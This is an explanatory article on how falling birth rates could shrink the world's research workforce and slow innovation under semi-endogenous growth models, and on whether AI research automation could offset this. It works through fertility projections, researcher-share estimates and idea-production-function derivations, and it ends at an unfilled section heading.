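# Depopulation, AI research automation and the timing of an innovation slowdown

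## Why would fewer people mean fewer new ideas, and how could AI change that?

Depopulation is a lasting fall in the population of a country or the world. When women have too few children for each generation to replace the one before, the population eventually starts to shrink. Much of the public discussion concerns pensions and ageing workforces, but economists who study long-run growth also worry about innovation. New ideas raise living standards, and a smaller population may in time supply fewer researchers to find them. A demographic slowdown is a fall in the rate of innovation caused by slower growth or shrinkage in the number of human researchers.

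A second trend, research automation, works in the opposite direction. AI systems now do research tasks that people did before, such as writing code or working through a derivation. Research automation is full once research needs no human researchers. If machines can search for new ideas, the number of people may matter much less for innovation.

### Birth rates and replacement

Demographers usually track births with the total fertility rate, the number of children a woman would have if she lived through today's birth rates at every age. Because this rate describes a single period, it can understate how many children a cohort (all the people born in the same year or span of years) will end up having if its women are having children later rather than having fewer. Replacement fertility is the rate at which each generation just replaces its parents. Where child mortality is low, it is about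 2.1 children per woman rather than 2, because some children die before they become parents and slightly more boys than girls are born. In poor countries more children die, and Aris (2026), in *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*, puts the worldwide replacement rate nearer 2.2.

The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) estimated world fertility at 2.25 births per woman, down from 3.31 in 1990. More than two-thirds of humanity live in countries with fertility below replacement, according to the Economics Observatory's *How could falling birth rates reshape the global economy?* In an abstract that appears in Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026), the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick judge that humanity as a whole is probably now below replacement, which no war or pandemic had ever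 caused. The disagreement is small, since 2.25 is within a few hundredths of the global replacement rate.

### Why the number of searchers matters

The link from births to innovation depends on ideas being non-rival, meaning that any number of people can use one at the same time without using it up. Most goods are rival. If one person eats an apple, nobody else can eat it. In a talk published as the San Francisco Fed's *Chad Jones* (2025), Charles "Chad" Jones, a growth economist at Stanford, gave the example of the mRNA vaccine against COVID-19, which scientists designed once and which benefited billions of people. In *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, Jones (2021) contrasts ideas with computers. To make a million workers more productive by giving them computers, a firm needs a million computers, but somebody has to write the code for a spreadsheet program only once.

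Paul Romer won a Nobel Prize for his insight into how ideas affect production. A company can double its output by building a second factory with the same machines and the same number of workers. It does not need a second design, because both factories can use the first one. If the company also finds a better design, output more than doubles. Income per person in an economy therefore depends on the total stock of ideas, whereas for capital the amount per worker matters, because a hundred tractors do less for each farmer when more farmers share them.

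A larger population has more people looking for ideas, and everyone can use whatever they find. When the population shrinks, the remaining people can still use all the existing ideas, but new ones arrive more slowly because fewer people are looking for them. Any single country's population matters little, because ideas cross borders. As Jones points out, nobody believes that Luxembourg's growth depends only on discoveries by its own researchers. The flow of new ideas depends on the combined research workforce of all the countries that produce them.

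### The idea production function

Economists put this reasoning into an equation, the idea production function, which gives the growth of technology from research effort and the technology already reached:

growth rate of A = α × S^λ × A^(−β)

A is the level of technology, usually measured by total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per unit of labour and capital combined. TFP is an imperfect measure because it also changes when an economy uses its workers and capital better or worse. Jones uses this to explain how TFP could fall for two decades in Italy and Spain even though the stock of ideas there clearly did not shrink.

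S is research effort, the total work that people and machines put into finding new ideas, adjusted for how productive each is. The constant α (alpha) only sets the scale. The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work. If λ is 1, doubling research effort doubles growth. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) uses a λ of 3/4, at which a hundredfold increase in research effort speeds up discovery only about thirtyfold. The exponent β (beta) captures how much harder ideas become to find as technology advances. The paper pairs that λ with a β of 2.4, at which doubling A cuts the growth from the same research effort to less than a fifth of what it was.

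What would keep growth steady? The right-hand side of the equation has to stay constant, so S^λ must rise exactly as fast as A^β. The first rises at λ times the growth rate of S and the second at β times the growth rate of A. Setting them equal gives

steady growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of S

With the values above, research effort that grows by 4% a year supports technology growth of 1.25% a year. Growth in A depends on *growth* in S. A research workforce of constant size, however large, would still make discoveries, but technology would advance by a smaller percentage each year. A model in which ideas get harder to find and lasting growth needs ever more research effort is called a semi-endogenous growth model.

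The case for a positive β comes largely from work by Nicholas Bloom, Jones and two colleagues, which Jones summarises. US research effort has risen about twentyfold since the 1930s, while TFP growth has stayed level or declined. Computer chips show the same pattern. By the end of the period studied, doubling the number of transistors on a chip took 18 times as much research effort as in the early 1970s. Estimates of β by field range from 0.2 for chips to 6 or 7 for corn and soybeans. For the economy as a whole, β is estimated at about 3 if λ is 1.

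*Artificial Intelligence and the Discovery of New Ideas* (Almeida, Naudé and Sequeira, 2024) reviews the dispute over this reading and reports a study by Klüppel and Knott that found no sign of ideas running out. The study's estimates correspond to a β slightly below zero, which means past discoveries make the next proportional improvement a little easier. Klüppel and Knott agreed that aggregate research productivity had declined, but they suspected the cause was how companies and universities organise research. If they are right, a constant number of researchers could sustain growth. Growth is harder to sustain with a shrinking number, and the value of β then makes less difference than one might expect.

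### When the number of people shrinks

Jones (2022), in *The End of Economic Growth?*, replaced the constant or growing population assumed in standard growth models with one that declines at a steady rate. In both versions of his model, with β equal to zero and β above zero, the stock of knowledge approaches a ceiling and living standards level off while the population shrinks toward zero. He called this the Empty Planet result, after a 2019 book on population decline by Darrell Bricker and John Ibbitson.

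In this model, living standards stop rising because each year's smaller population adds less knowledge than the year before, and the additions sum to a finite total. Living standards would fall if knowledge could also decay, as it has when some civilisations declined, but Jones left that possibility out of the main model.

He also treated everyone as a potential source of ideas, which simplifies the mathematics but ties research effort to population more tightly than it is in practice. Jones counts fewer than 10 million full-time researchers among more than 7 billion people, or one or two in every thousand, so a country can add researchers for a long time while its population falls. US income per person has grown 2% a year since 1950, and by his rough accounting population growth contributed only about 0.3 percentage points of that. Most of the rest came from longer schooling, a rising share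 of people in research and a better use of talent and capital. All of these have limits, since schooling, for example, can't keep getting longer. Once they are exhausted, population growth becomes the deciding factor, and estimating how long that will take requires calculating growth paths year by year.

Jones called his result "not a forecast" and named AI as one development that could prove it wrong as a prediction. In his 2021 article, he had already raised the prospect that AI "could augment or even replace people as researchers".

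### Adding machines to research effort

In the idea production function, S can include AI systems as well as people. MacAskill and Moorhouse measure the research effort of AI systems by the number of human researchers needed to make the same contribution. On that measure, a system that does the work of a thousand researchers adds a thousand to S.

The number of AI researchers can grow much faster than the number of human ones. A human researcher takes more than two decades to raise and train, and the supply depends on how many children parents choose to have. A company can build a data centre in a few years and then run as many copies of a model as the hardware allows. MacAskill and Moorhouse put the growth of human research effort at no more than about 4% a year, and population growth limits it in the long run. In 2025 they estimated that AI research effort was growing at least 25-fold a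 year, based on a roughly tenfold annual gain in efficiency and a 2.5-fold annual increase in the computing power available to run models. That figure assumes that 25 times as many copies do 25 times as much research, and the growth starts from a low base. But even if the estimate is much too high, AI research effort would still be growing far faster than human research effort.

AI that only makes each researcher more productive may not cure a demographic slowdown, because the result still depends on the number of researchers. When Almeida and colleagues modelled this case, ideas could grow explosively if the population was rising and collapse if it was falling. They also modelled AI that increases the effective number of researchers, and AI that helps researchers build on earlier discoveries. Their simulations made an economic growth explosion look unlikely, and they doubted that AI alone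 could speed up the discovery of ideas indefinitely. Two things weaken this as an argument against AI as a remedy for depopulation. First, making up for missing researchers takes much less than an explosion, since research effort only has to keep growing at roughly its old pace. Second, they set aside AI with human-level general ability as science fiction, although that is the kind most likely to stand in for a researcher.

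A harder problem is that research consists of many tasks, and AI may do some very well and others not at all. As Jones (2026) notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, people must still decide which hypothesis to test, and such weak links delay the large gains. Experiments can also slow research, because a drug trial takes time however much AI analysis went into the drug.

### An explosion or an empty planet

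Ben Jones and Chad Jones discussed both futures at a seminar in the early 2020s, organised by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), then at Oxford, and the University of Virginia. The seminar was subtitled "Artificial Intelligence Explosion or an Empty Planet?", and its transcript appears as GovAI's *Ben Jones & Chad Jones on Economic Growth in the Long Run*. Ben Jones, an economist at Northwestern University, presented work he had written with Chad Jones and Philippe Aghion. Chad Jones then presented the Empty Planet result.

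Ben Jones replaced people with capital in the idea production function. Unlike labour, capital can be made from an economy's own output. Better technology then raises output, some of that output goes into more machines, and the machines improve the technology further. If past discoveries also make new ones easier to find, productivity in the model becomes infinite at a finite date. Jones did not expect this to happen literally. Some tasks may be hard to automate, and progress in the rest would then add little to growth, just as decades of rapid gains in computing have not sped up growth in the whole economy. Good ideas may also run out, in which case AI would improve the search for ideas when few are left to find.

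Chad Jones modeled a shrinking population with people as "a necessary input" to new ideas, and growth died away. In his talk, he also warned against delaying a response. Parents in his model have fewer children than would be best for society because they do not take into account the discoveries their children might make for everyone else. A government could correct this, but as the population shrinks, the stock of knowledge per person rises, and one more person's discoveries add proportionally less to that stock. After a long enough delay, even a planner who cares about future generations would no longer choose to reverse the decline.

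Philip Trammell, an Oxford economist who commented on both papers, connected them by saying that machines able to do every research task could raise the growth rate even if ideas keep getting harder to find. A society heading for the empty planet might therefore need only enough research to get past the point at which AI can continue by itself. Rachael Ngai of the London School of Economics, the other discussant, thought that point was still far off. She cited software that could recognise Zumba dancing in a video but identified coffee drinking less than 10% of the time. Such evidence soon became outdated. In a San Francisco Fed talk in September 2025, Chad Jones described giving an AI model a problem about optimal population that had taken him a couple of hours at the whiteboard that morning. It returned five pages of correct equations in five minutes, though he added that the model also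 makes mistakes and that he had been lucky on the first try.

At the end of the GovAI seminar, he summed up the two papers by asking, "does the AI revolution come soon enough to avoid the empty planet?"

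## How long before falling birth rates reduce the number of researchers?

A fall in births does not affect the number of researchers for more than 25 years, because the people who were not born would have spent those years growing up and studying. After that, smaller cohorts gradually replace larger ones in laboratories and universities. Even then, the number of researchers can keep rising if a larger share of people choose research.

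### The peak in births

Annual births worldwide have probably peaked, although sources disagree about the year. The McKinsey Global Institute, an economics think tank, puts the maximum at 146 million births in 2012, according to Daily Citizen's *Global Population Has Passed ‘Peak Child’*. *With a Whimper*, by the economists Geruso and Spears, dates the peak to 2014. The Conversation's *Australians are having fewer babies* gives 142 million births in 2016 and about 129 million in 2021. If births stayed close to their maximum for several years, even a small revision of the data could move the peak. The size of the decline since then is less certain. *With a Whimper* uses a figure of around 140 million for 2022, well above The Conversation's figure for 2021. Many poor countries do not register every birth, so demographers have to estimate the total.

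In *Terra Incognita*, Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick (2026) explain why they expect the decline to continue. They split fertility in 236 countries since 1950 into a trend shared by all countries and a trend specific to each. The shared trend peaked in 1978, and national trends now drive fertility down. Of the national trends, 219 are negative and none has levelled off. The fall is concentrated in low- and middle-income countries and among poorer, less educated women. Aris notes that forecasters had expected these groups to keep the world average up.

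None of the usual explanations, such as housing costs or women's education, fits the whole pattern. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick suggest that modern life makes it harder to have a third child and easier to have none, but they call this a conjecture. They also point out that couples can only have a whole number of children. A modest change in circumstances can therefore move many couples from two children to one, and lower a cohort's fertility from 1.8 to 1.3.

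Fertility will probably recover somewhat as women who postponed having children have them later, but Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick expect the rebound to be small. They guess that fertility will stay near 1 in East Asia, around 1.2 in Latin America and perhaps 1.5 in Northern Europe, with only very religious societies holding at 1.8. They add that AI could change these forecasts.

### Why the population is still growing

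A population keeps growing for some time after its fertility drops below replacement, an effect demographers call momentum. Fernández-Villaverde explained it with a single family in an interview with the journalist Derek Thompson, *The Global Fertility Crisis Is Worse Than You Probably Think*. A couple with one child are not replacing themselves, but the child adds to the population while the grandparents are still alive. The population shrinks only when the grandparents die. The world has many such families now, because the large generation of women born in the 1980s and 1990s had their children in the 2010s. Fernández-Villaverde estimates that population decline starts 15 to 30 years after fertility falls below replacement.

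Births can hold up for a while even as each woman has fewer children, because the number of women of childbearing age is still growing. The United Nations expects the number of women aged 15 to 49 to rise from nearly 2 billion in 2024 to about 2.2 billion in the late 2050s. Today's youthful age structure accounts for 79% of the population growth that the UN expects by 2054, or about 1.4 billion people.

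Much of the coming population growth, however, will not add to the supply of researchers, because people are living longer and older people are the fastest-growing group. The UN expects 2.2 billion people to be 65 or older by the late 2070s, more than the number of children under 18. The year in which total population peaks is therefore a poor guide to when the number of potential researchers will peak.

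That date is disputed. In the central projection of the UN's 2024 revision, the latest edition the UN Population Division lists, world population rises from 8.2 billion in 2024 to about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, then falls to 10.2 billion by 2100. The UN now gives an 80% probability that population will peak this century, up from about 30% a decade earlier.

Other forecasters expect an earlier peak. The central scenario from the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA) in Austria puts it around 2080 (*What will society look like after the world's population hits its peak?*, 2026). The Global Burden of Disease project, led by the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) in Seattle, forecast a peak of 9.73 billion in 2064. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick expect a peak of about 9 billion around 2056, which is 1.3 billion lower and almost 30 years earlier than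 the UN projects.

These forecasts differ mainly because they assume different fertility rates. The UN expects world fertility to stay above 2.1 births per woman until around 2050, according to the IMF's *The Debate over Falling Fertility* (2025). The UN also expects birth rates to recover somewhat in countries whose populations have already peaked, as the American Enterprise Institute (AEI) points out. Fernández-Villaverde told Thompson that his projection coincides with the UN's low-fertility scenario. He said the two sides are arguing about "the second decimal", but such differences accumulate over half a century.

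Recent birth counts support the lower forecasts. In 37 countries with new data, parents had about 1.65 million fewer children than the UN had projected, a shortfall of 9.3%. In South Korea, UN demographers had projected 350,000 births for 2023, but the actual number was 230,000. Fernández-Villaverde suspects that the UN finds it hard to change its message after warning of a population bomb for 60 years, but this is speculation about motives and his case does not depend on it. Geruso and Spears add that no population with low fertility has yet returned to a sustained rate high enough to prevent decline.

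### Young adults

The number of young adults peaks decades before the total population does. The number of children aged 6 to 11 peaked at about 820 million in 2023, according to The Conversation. Those children will be in their late teens and early twenties in the mid-2030s, so the number of people aged 15 to 24 should peak around then, barring large changes in mortality.

UN projections have moved towards this earlier date. The UN's Department of Economic and Social Affairs (UN DESA, 2019) previously expected the world's youth population to peak around 2065 at nearly 1.4 billion. Its *World Population Highlights 2026* (UN DESA, 2026) implies about 1.28 billion young people in 2050, almost the same number as in 2025, so any growth over the next decade would be gone by mid-century.

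The total stays steady because growth in poorer countries offsets a decline in richer ones. In high- and upper-middle-income countries, which include China and employ most of the world's researchers, the number of young people is set to fall from 521 million in 2025 to below 400 million in 2050, a drop of almost 24%. In 51 of these countries, the decline is at least a quarter. Over the same period, the number in poorer countries is set to grow by 16%, from almost 760 million to nearly 880 million, with much of the increase in sub-Saharan Africa.

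The dates vary widely by region:

- **The more developed regions.** The number of young people peaked around 1980, according to the UN Population Division. Those who were 15 to 24 that year are now between 61 and 70, so the largest cohorts are retiring and every cohort behind them is smaller.
- **China, Germany, Japan and Russia.** These are among the 63 countries and areas whose total population peaked by 2024. Menozzi, Spoorenberg and Bassarsky (2024) report that this group will lose 14% of its people over 30 years, and that the share of working age is already falling.
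- **Brazil, Iran and Viet Nam.** Total population peaks between 2025 and 2054 in these countries and 45 others. In the group as a whole, the share of working age is still growing.
- **India.** Total population peaks at roughly 1.7 billion in the early 2060s and then drops by 12%, according to ThePrint's *India’s population to peak at 1.7 billion, in next 35 years*.
- **Sub-Saharan Africa.** The countries that are still growing reach 2.2 billion people in 2054 and 3.3 billion in 2100, with no peak in working-age numbers in sight.

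The United States, Canada and Australia also keep growing past 2054, but without immigration their populations would peak much sooner.

### From birth to a research career

Someone who enters university at 18 and spends ten years on a first degree and a doctorate finishes at 28. Many people take longer, while engineers in companies often start in their early twenties without a doctorate. If research careers start at about 28, a child born in 2027 would begin research in about 2055. If researchers do their best work about a decade into their careers, that child would contribute most in the mid-2060s.

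New researchers join a workforce made up of many cohorts, which slows the effect further. Suppose careers run from age 28 to 62, so that 35 cohorts are at work at any time, and births drop by 20% in 2027 and stay at that level. The research-age population is unaffected until 2055, when the first smaller cohort turns 28. Each year from then on, a smaller cohort replaces a full-sized one, and the total falls by about 0.6% of its original size. The full 20% decline is not reached until 2089, when the 2027 cohort is 62.

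Births began falling more than a decade ago. The largest cohorts, born between 2012 and 2016, will turn 28 between 2040 and 2044. After that, each year's intake of potential researchers will be smaller than the one before, unless births rise again.

The total research-age population peaks later than the intake, because the people retiring in the 2040s come from smaller cohorts than the newcomers. By a rough estimate, it should peak around 2070. The UN projects that the number of women aged 15 to 49 will peak in the late 2050s. Relatively few people die at these ages, so the number aged 28 to 62 should peak about 13 years later. The same reasoning applies to men.

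If births are as low as Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick expect, the number of researchers would peak sooner, plausibly in the 2050s. A peak before the early 2040s is very unlikely, because the number of people entering research will still be growing until then. They disagree with the UN mostly about children who have not been born yet, and those children won't affect the number of researchers until 2055. Even in 2070, they will make up only 16 of the 35 cohorts at work.

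The research workforce will age before it shrinks. As intakes get smaller, people in their fifties and sixties make up more of the total. High- and upper-middle-income countries had slightly more than one person aged 65 or older for every person aged 15 to 24 in 2025, and the UN expects almost three by 2050. If everyone retired five years later, extending careers from 35 to 40 years, there would be about 14% more researchers, but this gain would come only once and the average age would rise further. If researchers find fewer new ideas late in their careers, research effort could decline while the headcount is still rising.

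### The share of people who do research

The number of researchers is the research-age population multiplied by the share of it that does research:

R = N × s

For small changes, the growth rates of N and s can be added. If N shrinks by 0.5% a year and s rises by 2% a year, the number of researchers still grows by 1.5% a year. Something similar happened in Japan, where the working-age population has been shrinking since the mid-1990s. Research employment there still rose by 0.5% a year between 2002 and 2015, according to Jones (2023), in *The Outlook for Long-Term Economic Growth*. The rising share of researchers more than offset the shrinking population, but research employment grew far more slowly than the 3.3% a year of the previous two decades.

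Growth in research employment slowed elsewhere too. In the United States, it fell from 3.2% a year between 1981 and 2002 to 2.1% between 2002 and 2014. In the 15 countries that belonged to the European Union before 2004, it fell from 3.7% to 3.1%. At 3.1% a year, the number of researchers in those 15 countries still doubles in about 23 years, even though the number of young people there has been falling since around 1980.

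The share has done most of the work in the past. In full, Jones's accounting of the 2% annual growth in US income per person is:

| Source of growth | Percentage points a year |
|---|---|
| More education | 0.5 |
| A larger share of people in work | 0.2 |
| Better allocation of talent and other resources | 0.3 |
| A rising share of effort going into research | 0.7 |
| Population growth | 0.3 |

All the sources except population growth have an upper limit. Together they add up to 1.7 points, and education is already close to its limit. During the 20th century, average schooling in the US labour force rose by just under a year per decade, and each additional year made workers about 6% more productive. Schooling has nearly stopped rising among recent cohorts.

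The last two rows divide the contribution of rising research effort into 0.7 points from people changing occupation and 0.3 points from population growth. With the values given earlier for the idea production function (β = 3 and λ = 1), research effort has to grow by 3% a year to add one point to growth. The 0.7 points therefore correspond to a research share that rises by about 2.1% a year, doubling every 33 years, and the 0.3 points correspond to population growth of about 0.9% a year. Together these rates add up to 3%, close to the actual growth of US research employment before 2002.

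Jones warns that the size of the research contribution is less certain than the table suggests, partly because spending is an imperfect measure of research. US investment in intellectual property rose from around 1% of GDP in the 1930s to more than 6%, but that figure includes songs and films as well as research and development.

Only one or two people in every thousand now work full-time in research, so the share could in principle rise much further. If it doubled while the research-age population fell by a quarter, the world would have 50% more researchers than it has now. In practice, the share is limited by how many people have the ability and training to do research and by whether anyone is willing to pay them, and the richest countries already employ several times the world's average share.

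### Where more researchers could come from

Jones expects that worldwide research effort could keep rising for several decades even as population growth slows. He points to China and India, which each have as many people as the United States, Western Europe and Japan combined. In 1970, both were too poor to contribute much to frontier research. By 2013–2016, Tsinghua University in Beijing was producing more of the most highly cited papers in science, technology, engineering and mathematics than any other university.

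China can add researchers only by raising the share of its people who work in research, because its population is already falling and its youth population is among those shrinking fastest. Births may fall further, as a study that Thompson cites found that the proportion of young Chinese women with no desire for children rose from about 5% in 2012 to 47% in 2023. India's population is still growing and a low share of its people work in research, so it may add more researchers than any other country in the next few decades.

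Africa will add the most people, but those born there face the most obstacles to becoming researchers. The UN finds that countries with fast-growing youth populations also tend to invest the least in education and health. By 2050, low- and lower-middle-income countries will have 69% of the world's young people, up from 59% in 2025. Unless their education systems improve, this shift will lower the share of the world's people who become researchers, even if that share doesn't fall in any single country.

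For a rough estimate, suppose that a young person in the richer group of countries is four times as likely to become a researcher as one in the poorer group. Applying this ratio to the UN's figures gives a fall of about 13% in the number of future researchers among the world's young people between 2025 and 2050, although the total number of young people hardly changes. To prevent this, the share of young people in the poorer group who become researchers would have to rise by more than 40%. That is a large increase but not an extraordinary one over 25 years, since South Korea and China both achieved much larger ones.

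Migration can achieve some of the same gain sooner. A talented student who moves from a country with few laboratories to one with many becomes more likely to do research, which raises the share of the world's people who do research. But migration does not increase the number of people in the world, and richer countries will compete for the same students as their own youth populations shrink.

Women are another large source of potential researchers. They made up 4% of inventors on US patents in 1976 and 12% in 2020. If as many women as men became inventors, there would be about three-quarters more inventors, enough to offset decades of population decline. But at the average pace since 1976, women would not make up half of inventors until well into the 23rd century. Other professions have changed faster. White men's share of US jobs as doctors, lawyers and managers fell from 94% in 1960 to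 60% in 2010.

Jones also cites evidence that children who grow up around inventors are much likelier to become inventors themselves, and that girls and children in poor neighbourhoods have less of this exposure. If, as Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick find, the fall in births is concentrated among poorer and less educated women, the children not being born are on average those who would have been least likely to become researchers under present conditions. The loss to research in the 2050s may then be smaller than the fall in births suggests. But these are also the children whose talent better schools could have brought into research, so the fall in births shrinks the pool of untapped talent that is supposed to make up for it.

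### When researcher numbers could peak

Once a population has settled into steady decline, its fertility rate determines how fast the research share must rise to keep the number of researchers level. Each generation is smaller than the last by the ratio of fertility to replacement fertility. With 30 years between generations, a fertility rate F implies

annual change in population ≈ (F / 2.1)^(1/30) − 1

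At a fertility rate of 1.75, the long-run value in IIASA's central scenario, the population shrinks by about 0.6% a year. At 1.5 it shrinks by 1.1%, and at 1.2 by almost 2%. The research share grew by about 2% a year in Jones's accounting, and growth at that rate could offset any of these declines for as long as it continued. At a fertility rate of 1.5, the share would have to double about every 63 years to keep the number of researchers from falling.

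The decline may last for centuries. Geruso and Spears cite a forecast by the statisticians Adrian Raftery and Hana Ševčíková that gives a 90% chance of world fertility staying below replacement until 2300. In IIASA's central scenario, world population in 2100 is only 2.4% below its peak, but by 2300 it falls a further 58%, to about 4.2 billion. Estimates that far ahead depend heavily on the assumptions, and IIASA's scenarios for 2300 range from about 1 billion people to more than 15 billion.

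For the date of the peak in researcher numbers, the path of the share matters more than the choice between population projections. Rough dates for three possible paths are:

| Share of people who do research | Peak in the world's number of researchers |
|---|---|
| Stays at today's level in each country | By the 2030s |
| Rises until about 2050, then levels off | Between 2050 and 2070 |
| Rises by 2% a year throughout the century | After 2100 |

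The early date follows from where researchers live now. If the share of people who do research stayed fixed in each country, population growth in India and Africa would add few researchers, while Europe, Japan and China would lose many. The middle dates are when the world's research-age population is likely to peak, in the 2050s under the lower population forecasts and in about 2070 under the UN's. On the last path, the share of people worldwide who do research would more than quadruple by 2100, to between five and nine in every thousand. That would require countries that now have few researchers to train them on the scale that rich countries do.

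The middle path seems the most likely. Research employment was still growing in all the rich economies that Jones examined, and China and India have only recently begun to contribute on a large scale, so a peak by the 2030s would require growth to stop suddenly. Growth of 2% a year for the rest of the century would require several large reserves of potential researchers to become available one after another, and the slowdown since 2002 is a reason to doubt that this will happen.

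Nearly everyone who will be old enough to start a research career before 2055 is already alive. Until then, the number of researchers depends on how many of these people get a good education and find a research job. A rise in births beginning in 2027 would not affect that number for 28 years.

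## When would slower growth in researcher numbers slow innovation?

In semi-endogenous growth models, innovation slows as soon as the number of researchers starts to grow more slowly, even while that number is still rising. If it peaks between 2050 and 2070, the demographic slowdown could begin decades earlier.

### The slowdown before the peak

With the values from *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (λ = 0.75 and β = 2.4), researcher growth of 4% a year keeps TFP growing at 1.25% a year. Each year's progress makes ideas harder to find, so the same research effort would produce 3% less growth the next year (2.4 × 1.25%). The 4% increase in researchers offsets this by raising growth by 3% (0.75 × 4%).

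Suppose the number of researchers now grows by only 2% a year. In the first year, the additional researchers raise TFP growth by 1.5%, while the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas still lowers it by 3%, so TFP growth falls from 1.25% to about 1.23%. That change would be hard to notice, but growth keeps falling until it settles at 0.625%, where the two effects cancel out again. About half of the decline happens in the first 27 years.

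In practice, researcher growth would probably slow gradually. If it fell in a straight line from 4% in 2027 to zero in 2060, TFP growth would have fallen by almost a third, to about 0.86%, by the time the number of researchers peaked in 2060. The loss up to that point would still be modest, with the world making about 29 years' worth of progress in 33 years.

### When the number of researchers stays constant

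With a constant number of researchers, only the level of technology changes on the right-hand side of the idea production function. If A grows at the rate g, then A^(−β) shrinks at the rate βg, and so does growth itself:

dg/dt = −β × g²

The solution is

g(t) = g0 / (1 + βg0t)

where g0 is the initial growth rate and t is the number of years since researcher numbers stopped growing. The formula is easier to follow upside down, because 1/g goes up by β every year. It starts at 1/0.0125, or 80, and rises by 2.4 a year. After 33 years it reaches 160, which means that growth has halved to 0.625%.

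The next halving takes twice as long, about 67 years, because when progress slows, the difficulty of finding new ideas also rises more slowly. Technology keeps improving without limit, but TFP takes 143 years to double, compared with 55 at the old rate.

### When the number of researchers shrinks

If researcher numbers shrink at a rate η (eta), their contribution S^λ shrinks at the rate λη. Jones solved the equation for this case:

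A(t) = A0 × [1 + (βg0/λη) × (1 − e^(−ληt))]^(1/β)

The growth rate is then

g(t) = g0 × e^(−ληt) / [1 + (βg0/λη) × (1 − e^(−ληt))]

For a decline of 1% a year, λη is 0.0075 and βg0 is 0.03, so βg0/λη equals 4. Growth halves after about 24 years, when e^(−0.0075t) = 5/6. As t increases, the exponential term approaches zero and the square bracket approaches 5. TFP therefore approaches 5^(1/2.4), or about 1.96 times its initial level, and never doubles. Half of that rise comes in the first 65 years.

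The table compares four paths. In each one, TFP growth starts at 1.25% and researcher growth changes immediately to the rate in the first column.

| Yearly growth in researchers | TFP growth after 25 years | After 50 years | After 100 years | TFP after 100 years (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 1.25% | 1.25% | 1.25% | 3.5 |
| 2% | 0.95% | 0.82% | 0.70% | 2.4 |
| 0% | 0.71% | 0.50% | 0.31% | 1.8 |
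| −1% | 0.62% | 0.38% | 0.19% | 1.6 |

Over the first few decades, the end of growth in researcher numbers slows innovation more than the shrinkage that follows. TFP growth halves in 33 years if the number of researchers stays constant, in 28 years if it shrinks by 0.5% a year, and in 19 years if it shrinks by 2% a year. The speed of the decline has a larger effect on the ceiling on technology, which is about 2.5 times today's level if researcher numbers shrink by 0.5% a year and 1.6 times if they shrink by 2%.

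These results assume that people never lose knowledge. *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* (Le Van, Nguyen-Trong and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which some knowledge goes out of date each year. In the simplest form of the model, a steadily shrinking population eventually makes technology decline. With the same λ and β, a population that shrinks by 1% a year would lose about 0.3% of its technology a year, if knowledge goes out of date at least that fast.

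### How much the results depend on β and λ

Bloom, Jones and their colleagues estimated a β of 3.1 for the US economy, assuming that λ is 1. If λ is 0.75, crowding explains part of the fall in research productivity, and β drops to 2.4. Jones's article on population decline also sets λ at 0.75 but uses a β of about 2. With that β and a research workforce shrinking by 1% a year, TFP would end up at 2.08 times its initial level. Whether TFP ever doubles therefore depends on a difference in β that is well within the margin of error.

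The estimate of β also depends on the choice of data. Bloom and his colleagues measured research effort by dividing research spending by the wages of skilled workers. *Online Appendix to "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2019) reports results for two other wage measures, which lower β for the whole economy from 3.1 to 2.5 or 2.6. Nearly all the technologies studied still had a positive β. Cotton was an exception under one measure of research, by which its research productivity rose.

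Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, tried to estimate both exponents from the same US data for 1948 to 2014. Their best estimates were 5.4 for β and 1.3 for λ, with standard errors of about 2.5 and 0.8. Research effort and TFP rose together so steadily that their effects were almost impossible to separate. For that purpose, the 67 years of data were equivalent to only about three independent observations.

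Ruling out negative values of λ allows a much more precise estimate of the ratio λ/β, about 0.25 with a standard error of 0.06. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* implies a ratio of 0.31, and *The Future of U.S. Economic Growth* (2014) gives 0.38. If researcher numbers grow by 4% a year, these three values give long-run TFP growth of about 1%, 1.25% and 1.5% a year.

However, the ratio does not determine how quickly growth slows. Halving both exponents leaves the ratio the same but makes the slowdown take twice as long. In the next table, TFP growth always starts at 1.25%.

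| β | λ | Years until growth halves, constant researchers | Years until growth halves, researchers shrink 1% a year | Ceiling on TFP if they shrink (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | never | 92 | 5.3 |
| 1.2 | 0.375 | 67 | 49 | 3.8 |
| 2.4 | 0.75 | 33 | 24 | 1.96 |
| 3.1 | 1 | 26 | 19 | 1.67 |
| 5.4 | 1.3 | 15 | 11 | 1.40 |

The smaller values are plausible, since a review in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) reports that earlier studies put the exponent on research effort between about 0.1 and 0.85. A halving time of 33 years is therefore a reasonable middle estimate, but 15 and 67 years are both compatible with the evidence. SIEPR's *A shrinking global population could slow technological progress* describes models like Jones's as more useful for illustrating how different factors might shape the future than for describing an economy literally.

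A demographic decline may call for a somewhat higher λ. In work that *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* cites, Ekerdt and Wu argue that about half of the apparent crowding among researchers is a fall in their average ability. The most able people go into research first, so those who join as the field expands tend to be less able. But smaller birth cohorts contain fewer people at every level of ability, including the highest. If λ is about 0.875, a research workforce shrinking by 1% a year brings TFP to a ceiling of 1.86 instead of 1.96, a small change compared with the uncertainty about β.

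Erdil and colleagues' data also do not rule out a λ of zero, in which case the number of researchers would have no effect on TFP. By a standard test, a pattern at least as strong as the one they found would appear about 13% of the time if there were no effect. They conclude that anyone who believes growth in the number of researchers has driven US productivity must have other reasons for believing it.

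There are reasons to think that the number of researchers affects innovation. Somebody has to do the research, and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* cites suggestive historical evidence, such as a study of German Jewish émigrés and American invention. A weak test is also a poor reason to conclude that λ is zero, since the same data are equally compatible with a λ above 2. But the exact dates from the formulas deserve much less confidence than the direction of the effect.

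### Hanson's estimate

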